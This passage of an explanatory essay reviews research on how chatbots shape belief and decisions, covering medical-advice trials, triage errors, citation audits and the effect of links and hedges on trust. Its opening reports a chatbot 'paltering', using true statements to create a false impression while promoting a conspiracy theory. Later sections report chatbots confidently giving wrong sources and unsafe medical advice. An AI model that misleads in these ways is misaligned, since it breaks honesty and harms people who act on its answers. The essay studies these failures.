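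Checking each claim would expose invented evidence, but it would not always reveal that a chatbot is trying to mislead. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate claims, it refused to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, and its effect on belief fell by roughly two-thirds, but it still raised belief by almost five points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could list real cases of governments hiding medical experiments and leave the user to conclude that a particular vaccine is another.

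Slanted text can also teach people facts. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people remembered more facts from ChatGPT's summaries of historical events than from Wikipedia articles, even when the researchers had given the summaries a political slant. ChatGPT had received the test questions and answers in advance, so the study did not test its accuracy. A quiz like those in the election studies could miss the slant completely, because readers would get the facts right.

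Telling people about a chatbot's motives is one possible defence against political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before the conversation helped. But suspicion can also make people reject good information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less able to correct the mistake when participants were told in a short message that it was biased against their side.

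## Members of the public seeking medical advice from chatbots

One in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to polling that Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) cite in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The paper reports a randomised trial, led from the University of Oxford, that tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. It appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

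### Ten scenarios and three models

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever, and revised them until they all agreed on the best next step. The five options were self-care at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each set of symptoms could indicate. The scenarios included irrelevant details about diet and habits, so participants had to work out what mattered.

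Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults worked through up to two scenarios each, imagining that the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it replies) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants chose a next step and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

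When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. When people used the same models, fewer than 34.5% of responses in each of the three groups named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right next step.

The control group was better at naming relevant conditions, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that it named one roughly 45% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the next step, and about 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the symptoms were. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

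In a short summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment. That is true of naming conditions, but the groups did about equally badly at the choice that determines what care a person receives. People who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

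### Where the information was lost

The researchers also counted how often a relevant condition came up while participants were talking to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right next step when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
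| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points below their rate when given the full scenario. Participants then named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their final answers. The larger drop therefore came after the models had made a correct suggestion.

Part of the earlier loss came from information people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 participants had given only some of the necessary information in their first message. Seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

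Omitting one detail could change the advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, who had also said the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency, but sudden onset is an important warning sign that the first person hadn't mentioned. Even so, a terrible headache with a stiff neck should have prompted a question about how the headache began.

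The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In another, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One participant in the UK received part of an American phone number and advice to call Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line.

Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Some had narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others noticed the model's mistake and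 steered it back to the right answer.

Two smaller studies suggest why choosing well is hard. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated several chatbots' replies to patients' questions. The physicians found clear differences in quality, but the laypeople rated all the chatbots about equally highly. The most important part of a reply can also be easy to miss. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians examined ten replies in which GPT-5 had corrected a patient's false assumption. In three, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text, and the rest could still help the patient carry out a bad plan. For example, a model may warn against a dangerous diet and then explain what to monitor while following it.

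### Accurate answers and good decisions

The trial distinguishes the accuracy of a model's answer from the quality of the decision a person makes after reading it. The decision also depends on what the person tells the model, which suggestions they notice and whether they believe them, so better medical knowledge in the model improves only one part of the process.

A model can be good at naming a condition without being good at deciding what to do about it. Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming a relevant condition but the worst at choosing the next step. The 94.9% average for naming conditions is generous, because a list needed only one relevant condition to count as correct, and longer lists are more likely to include one. The models' 56.3% for next steps is closer to measuring what a patient needs, and the gap between the models and their users is smaller on that measure.

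Common methods of testing medical models did not predict how well people would do when using them. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a model told to act as a patient. These simulated patients did much better than real people, choosing the right next step 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results also varied far less, and they often did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

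Doctors also fail to use good advice from AI. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for real cases that other doctors had referred to specialists. Those who could consult GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but they often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested, and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Medical training evidently doesn't remove the problem, although laypeople have less knowledge to help them recognise a good suggestion.

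### Explanations that mislead

Unlike the Oxford trial, where participants got whatever the models wrote, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) controlled the advice. The study gave 111 medical students 25 exam-style questions about diagnosis. The students had finished their basic courses but had not begun their main hospital training, so they knew more than the public but much less than doctors. One group saw correct AI-written explanations, another saw plausible but wrong ones, and a third saw none.

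Solan (2026) reports in *Study* that students without explanations answered 21% of the questions correctly. Misleading explanations reduced this to 9%, while correct ones raised it to 23%, which was not a significant gain. Both kinds of explanation raised students' average confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. With correct explanations, students were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but with misleading ones their confidence was about the same either way.

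Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The harm is clear from the figures, but the lack of benefit is harder to explain. Exam questions of this kind usually have four or five options, so the students without help did about as well as if they had guessed. In the misleading group, 70% of wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted, so students chose that option on about 64% of all questions. If students had followed the correct explanations as readily, they would have scored far above 23%. The two sets of explanations may have differed in how directly they pointed to an answer, or the correct reasoning may have been harder for beginners to follow.

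Other experiments did find a benefit from good advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who could consult a model diagnosed joint and immune diseases more accurately than either students without one or the model alone. A study of skin disease found both gains and losses in the same group of people. Participants saw medical images with an AI prediction, sometimes with an explanation, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that written explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If the two figures are comparable, such explanations help laypeople on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the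 time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was wrong.

### Liver tests in AI Overviews

A person who asks a chatbot about symptoms can add details or ask a follow-up question. An AI Overview usually answers a short search query, with no information about the person who typed it. According to Android Authority, a Guardian investigation in early 2026 found errors in the health advice in these summaries that experts called "alarming" and "dangerous".

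The best-known example was the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* says the overview replied with ranges of numbers. But normal results vary with age, sex, ethnicity and the specific test, and some of the ranges differed substantially from accepted medical guidance, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Someone with serious liver disease could compare their results with those numbers, conclude that they were healthy and put off further tests. They might have no other warning, because liver disease can progress without obvious symptoms.

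A reference range can be correct for one laboratory's test and one group of patients but mislead a reader to whom it does not apply. This kind of error is hard to catch by checking sources, because the linked page may well contain the range.

Google removed the overviews for certain liver test searches after The Guardian presented its findings. Android Authority noted that the removals covered only specific phrases, not health searches as a whole, so they do little for someone who asks the same question in different words. The investigation could not show how common such errors are, because journalists look for failures rather than sample ordinary searches. Oumi measured 91% accuracy for overviews on trivia questions, but that figure does not show how common errors are in health answers either.

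### How current models do on health questions

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. Wu and colleagues write that models now score too high on the traditional tests of medical knowledge for those tests to tell good models apart. Their own benchmark tests whether a model can recommend what a doctor should do next in a real case. They tested 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians, and found that following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinicians' tools, which retrieve medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates.

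More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, which the public would find especially hard to notice. But the cases came from doctors writing to specialists, so they were harder than most questions people ask a chatbot and described in more medical detail. For patients' own questions, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found between 5% and 13% of chatbot replies were unsafe.

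Chatbots still judge urgency poorly, sometimes overstating it and sometimes understating it. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested it with 60 written scenarios and published the results on 23 February. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls this the first independent safety evaluation of the product. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment (Healthcare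 Brew, 2026). That is a reasonable legal description, but people who ask how soon they need a doctor will probably act on the reply.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested models on 112 psychiatric cases, divided equally among four levels of urgency, and found that they tended to overestimate urgency. In one version of the test, GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 emergencies but assigned the right level in only 42.9% of cases, and on average it rated cases about two-thirds of a level too high. Overestimating urgency is the safer mistake for someone in a mental health crisis, but if millions of people received such advice for minor problems, emergency departments would fill with patients who did not need them. Bean and colleagues warn of this risk, although they found no clear sign of it in their trial.

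Patients also upload their own scans for chatbots to read, according to The Decoder. It reports that chatbots' accuracy on X-rays is rising fast, but that they still cannot identify when they are likely to be wrong.

### Newer trials with patients and the public

If part of the problem is that users leave out symptoms, a chatbot could interview them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google with 13,917 Americans who used the Fitbit health app between June 2025 and April 2026. They described their own symptoms, unlike the Oxford participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini models. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions or kept the conversation going for a minimum number of turns before giving a final list of possible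 causes.

The researchers compared these lists with the diagnoses that 1,228 participants said they had received from a health professional. A list counted as correct if any of its first five entries matched. The four interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. Versions that followed the standard questions doctors learn (77.5% correct) did not differ significantly from those that chose their own (72.1%). A 2015 review cited in the paper found that 23 older online symptom checkers put the right diagnosis first in only 34% of evaluations, a stricter measure than a match in the first five.

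In 517 of the cases, clinicians read the same conversations and wrote their own lists, which were less accurate than the chatbot's. The clinicians could not question or examine the patients, so this does not show that the chatbot would outperform a doctor in a consultation. Most participants never reported a diagnosis, and some of those who did may have misremembered it or known it before they described their symptoms.

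The trial by Breda and colleagues is good evidence that chatbots should ask more questions, but it addresses only the earlier of the two losses in the Oxford trial. A user who receives five possible causes still has to decide which to take seriously and whether to see a doctor, and Breda and colleagues did not measure those decisions.

A Google chatbot has also taken medical histories from 98 patients in a clinic. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients were better off. Unlike these patients, people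 using chatbots at home have no physician watching.

The most direct evidence of better decisions comes from a study of an AI symptom checker by Cotte and colleagues. In a summary for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, Xi (2026) reports that people were less uncertain after using it and used health services more appropriately. This is encouraging because the study looked at the care people sought as well as what they intended. But people's plans can also change because symptoms ease or they have had time to think, so a change after using the symptom checker is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. A dedicated symptom checker may also work quite differently from a general chatbot.

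### What people would do without a chatbot

Many people turn to chatbots because they can't see a doctor soon. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine, which argues that people increasingly use chatbots for health more because they can't get care than because they like the technology. Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher on the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real". Official alternatives can also fail. Bender's friend waited a long time for an advice nurse who could not help.

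Web search, the usual alternative, also has serious faults. Health information online is often fragmented and inconsistent, and search results can emphasize severe but unlikely diseases, which makes anxious people more anxious, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. A chatbot can combine the information, relate it to the details a person gives and answer follow-up questions at any hour. In the Oxford trial, people using 2024 models were no worse at choosing a next step than people using their usual methods, who chose wrongly more than half the time.

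That comparison was also demanding, because most of the control group could use the NHS website, which is free, written for patients and familiar to many people in Britain. Where no such site exists, or where people don't know which site to trust, a chatbot might do better against the alternatives. The participants were not ill, and people who are in pain or afraid may search less carefully or describe their symptoms less clearly.

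Some people who ask a chatbot for medical advice would otherwise do nothing. Wu and colleagues estimated that taking no action could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than following the advice of any of the 24 systems they tested. Doctors had already thought those cases serious enough to consult a specialist, so doing nothing would be less dangerous for most of the complaints people bring to a chatbot. Even an imperfect chatbot could be valuable if its advice led someone to see a doctor about a serious symptom they would otherwise ignore, but it could do great harm if someone who was about to call an ambulance followed its advice to wait until the next day.

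## What citations and warnings do to trust

A chatbot that cites its sources seems to combine the speed of a direct answer with the openness of a list of links. Someone who doubts a figure can open the page cited beside it, which users of the GPT-3.5 tool in the SUV experiment could not do. But this helps only if the linked page contains the answer and people open it when the chatbot is wrong. A link may also sway readers who never open it by making the answer look researched. Chatbots can also mark doubtful answers with colours or phrases such as "I'm not sure".

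### Tracing a quotation to its source

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. They took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries, and marked the replies by hand. They reported the results that March in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

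The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts (67%), expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of 200 excerpts, and Gemini gave a completely correct answer just once. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more queries than it answered.

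Perplexity Pro ($20 a month) and Grok 3 ($40 a month) answered more questions correctly than the free versions. They also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often.

CJR reports that 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages, sometimes even when it had named the right article. Other tools linked to copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News. The original publisher loses a visit, but readers can check a quotation just as well in a faithful copy. A link to the wrong article is worse for readers than a dead one, because they may have to read the whole page to discover that the passage isn't there.

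Agreements between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee correct citations. Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately. But ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner also had a deal with OpenAI. Some publishers had blocked the tools from collecting their pages, so the researchers expected the tools to decline to identify excerpts from those publishers.

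The test favoured ordinary search. Google could not have failed, because the researchers used only excerpts whose source appeared in its first three results. They also ran each query only once, although chatbots' replies vary. Few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, and citing sources is easier for a tool that answers a question from pages it has just retrieved, because it already has their addresses. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how often the tools of early 2025 gave wrong citations in everyday use than of their tendency to guess when they should have declined to answer.

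### Audits of answers about the news

Later in 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed replies to ordinary news questions. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the results as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Of about 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, 45% had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of replies, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its replies, largely because of its sourcing.

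Sourcing faults were more common than major inaccuracies, so many replies must have been broadly right but hard to verify. The assessors knew the stories well, but they worked for organisations whose reporting the chatbots used, so they may have been stricter about attribution than an ordinary reader.

Web access can also lead a chatbot to bad sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. Between August 2024 and August 2025, according to The Decoder, the share of replies that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. The share that debunked the claim must therefore have risen too, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise in false answers and the fall in refusals to web access and to developers' decision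 to let chatbots answer more questions.

Chatbots seem to have improved since then. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) reports on a test that NPR and NewsGuard built from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse.

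Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found more to criticise in the same month. When its staff asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, several models gave them misinformation, some even after Full Fact had published a correction. Publishing accurate information online therefore does not ensure that a chatbot will find it or use it. Both tests concentrated on known falsehoods, so neither shows how often chatbots are wrong about ordinary news.

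Full Fact's regular benchmark covers a wider range of questions, from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Many replies were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The common faults were presenting old figures as current, attributing claims to sources inconsistently, and giving a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. As with the liver test ranges, a citation may not expose that last error.

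### Checking one claim at a time

A single verdict on a whole reply doesn't show how much of it the sources support. For their 2023 paper *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people compare individual sentences with the pages cited for them. Across the four tools they tested, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Replies that seemed more useful tended to have less support. The researchers suggested that tools that copied closely from their sources were easy to verify but often less helpful. The four products are now obsolete, but the finding is a reason not to treat how useful a reply seems as a sign of good sourcing.

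A single sentence can contain several claims, and the cited page may support only some of them. Oumi and Xu and colleagues checked AI Overviews claim by claim. Suppose a chatbot writes that an advice line is free, open all night and staffed by registered nurses. The linked page might confirm the opening hours but leave out the cost. A claim-by-claim check splits the sentence into three statements and rewords each so that it makes sense alone ("the advice line is free").

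A reply can score perfectly for agreement with its sources and still be false, because those sources may be propaganda. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a rating of the source. Its method splits a reply into claims and records whether a credible or a non-credible page supports each one. This separates well-sourced claims from those that accurately repeat a bad source.

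Researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They worded each claim in six ways, three as if from a user who wanted to verify it and three as if from a user who already believed it.

| Chatbot | Sources per reply | Credible share of rated sources | Non-credible share | Replies citing a disinformation site |
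|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80% | 1.1% | 4% |

Non-credible sources were rare, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited so many pages that about one reply in seven included a disinformation site. A long list of sources can look thorough, but it is also more likely to include a bad page. Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sites in replies about Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them connected to Russian propaganda outlets. When GPT-5 used its "thinking" mode, which reasons for longer before replying, 0.4% of its sources were non-credible, compared with 2.2% without it. Whether the user doubted or believed the claim made little difference.

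A chatbot may cite a propaganda site to show where a false story began, so such a citation is not always a mistake. Checking each claim can distinguish this from relying on the site, which counting sites cannot do. However, the method is also generous to the chatbot, because when a passage had no link of its own, Vykopal and colleagues compared it with every page cited in that conversation. Software can do this easily, but a reader is unlikely to open 20 links to find the one that supports a sentence.

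### The effect of a link on people who don't open it

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how links affect readers' trust in AI answers. In spring 2024, 4,927 American adults read answers from an early version of AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw only the text, while another saw the same text with clickable links. Both groups rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

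Links raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect that is less than a tenth of the usual spread between ratings. It remained significant (p = 0.03) in a stricter test, in which the researchers repeatedly reshuffled the group assignments to see how often chance alone would produce a difference this large.

To test whether the quality of the links mattered, the researchers prepared a second version of seven answers, replacing one link in each. In five answers the new link was broken, and in the other two it led to an irrelevant page. These versions scored only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.05. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are wrong or invented. However, the comparison shows only that readers did not notice one bad link per answer. An answer in which every link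 was invented might have scored lower.

An answer they left out of that comparison is better evidence for their conclusion. Google's reply about government policies to fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The error was Google's own and was evident from the source's title. Even so, people who saw this answer with its links trusted it significantly more than people who saw it without them.

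Participants had little reason to check the answers, since they received $2.40 whatever they did and nobody asked them which answers were correct. Those shown links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made 0.33 more clicks, which suggests that they opened at most about one link for every three answers. In everyday use, only a small minority of people who see an AI Overview open its sources, so a link's effect on people who don't open it may matter more than its value to the few who do.

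The same experiment gives weaker evidence that people trust AI less than ordinary search. Another group saw the same text presented as a standard search result and trusted it 0.04 points more, but this difference was not statistically significant in the reshuffling test (p = 0.27). People were somewhat more willing to share the text with a friend when they thought it came from ordinary search.

### Random links and the people who checked them

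Everyone in Li and Aral's experiment read the same answers, but in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own in March 2024. The replies came with zero, one or five citations, shown as small bracketed numbers that revealed a web address when participants moved the mouse over them. Some participants got relevant search results as links, while others got links from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about cookery.

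People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but by less than a point on a ten-point scale. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

That last difference is puzzling, because participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. On the rest, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one. Some of the difference may therefore come from differences between the people in the two groups (110 with relevant links and 87 with random ones) rather than from the links. When participants did check random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking seems to have removed the trust that a random citation added, without making people distrust the answer.

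Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less, but checking didn't necessarily cause their distrust. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means no longer watching them, as when a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car and goes home. On this view, citations reassure most readers by showing that the answer can be checked, and only readers who already have doubts check it. Hovering over a citation number is also a very limited check, since it shows the page's address but none of its text.

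The name of the source may reassure people too. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey on how the publishers cited in AI answers affect the answers' credibility. A BBC report quoted by CJR warns that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. Relying on a familiar name is reasonable when the citation is correct, but the Tow Center's test found tools attaching such names to articles those publishers had not written.

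### Trusting less and judging better

A warning might correct the excess trust that links can create, but it can also lower trust without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong, and a reader believes them all. A general warning makes the reader reject one answer in five, whether right or wrong. The reader avoids 2 false beliefs but loses 18 true ones. A better warning might make the reader reject 6 of the wrong answers and only 5 of the right ones. This second warning is far more useful, even though it reduces trust less. To distinguish the two kinds of warning, researchers have to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. The gap between the two rates shows how well people can tell the difference.

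Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting and measured only its effect on trust. Orange marked statements for which Google had found conflicting evidence or none, and green marked those with supporting evidence. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. On average, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points. The researchers conclude that it makes people less trusting whether it signals high or low confidence, which would make it a poor guide to which statements to trust.

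Their own figures suggest otherwise, because answers with only orange marks scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If about half of the highlighted answers had only orange marks, those with both colours scored about the same as unmarked answers, and the orange-only answers account for nearly all of the fall in trust. No group saw only green marks, so the experiment could not show the effect of marking high confidence alone. The fall in trust may have been justified, because the researchers put orange on claims that other sources disputed. The red marks in the SUV experiment also improved people's choices, though they mostly appeared where the model was wrong.

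### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how warnings in words affected whether people's final answers were right. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three also saw replies that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, four right and four wrong. The first of these groups saw the replies unchanged. For the second, half the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but".

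People who saw unhedged replies answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that gain was not significant. People without AI did best, at 74.2%, and took 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1 for those who saw unhedged replies. Because half the replies were wrong, the result for people without AI is weak evidence of how they would compare with users of a better chatbot. By the same calculation as for Shaw and Nave's assistant, unhedged replies would have helped on these questions if about 75% of them had been right.

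Because every question had two possible answers, the results also show how often people agreed with right and wrong replies.

| Replies | Agreed when the reply was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any reply | 89% | 67% | 22 |
| First-person group, replies without a hedge | 92% | 56% | 36 |
| First-person group, replies with a hedge | 89% | 48% | 41 |
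| Impersonal group, replies without a hedge | 95% | 67% | 28 |
| Impersonal group, replies with a hedge | 83% | 52% | 31 |

First-person hedges lowered trust and made people much less likely to accept wrong answers, but had little effect on how often they accepted right ones. People still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers that came with a hedge. The comparison between right and wrong answers was exploratory, with about 90 to 100 people in each group, and the estimates have wide margins of error.

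The improvement is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges must have worked by sending people to better evidence. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged replies, compared with 23% of the others. Searching took a little time, but it would usually confirm a correct reply and might reveal the error in a wrong one. People in this group were also better at rejecting wrong replies that had no hedge, which suggests that a few expressions of doubt had made them more careful throughout.

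Random hedges would help less with a more accurate chatbot. Within the first-person group, adding a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the reply was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when it was right. At those rates, random hedging lowers overall accuracy once more than about 74% of replies are right. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong replies and lowered it by 11.7 on right ones, which puts the threshold at about 57%. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would therefore need to hedge mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

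Participants' comments may explain the difference between the two wordings. People who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the AI's limits (21%, compared with 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources. Someone who thinks the question has no clear answer has less reason to look elsewhere. But people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two wordings, so this explanation may be unnecessary.

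First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no hedges. A company that judges its chatbot by how often people return could therefore remove hedges that improve users' answers.

### Reading the links or only their titles

Kim and colleagues also compared what people said about links with what they did. Depending on the group, participants said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of titles as reading the sources. One participant explained that if a title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer". Surveys may therefore exaggerate how much people check, including the one in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough'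 for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

People judge answers better when they can see the evidence. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 Americans rate the accuracy of nine AI-written answers, of which three were true, three contained a small error and three were badly wrong. For example, the true answer about what happens when someone swallows gum was that it passes through the body. The version with a small error added that gum often blocks the intestines, and the badly wrong version was that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

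One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to search Google themselves. Both kinds of search results led people to rate the false answers as less accurate than the first group did. Only people who searched for themselves also rated the true answers as more accurate, and they were more confident in their ratings.

This is stronger evidence for checking than the studies that found no link between checking and accuracy, because Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned who would search. Their task was also easier, because the questions came from a set of common misconceptions, which many websites correct, whereas Yazan and colleagues chose facts on which websites conflict. Nahar and colleagues also typed the query in advance and required a screenshot of the results, so nobody in the third group could skip the search.

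## Air Canada's chatbot and the duty to check

People judge answers better when they search for themselves, but most don't. If someone then loses money over a wrong answer, a court may have to decide whether that person should have checked it or the company should have got it right. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a case in which Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted the answer it gave.

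### The bereavement fare

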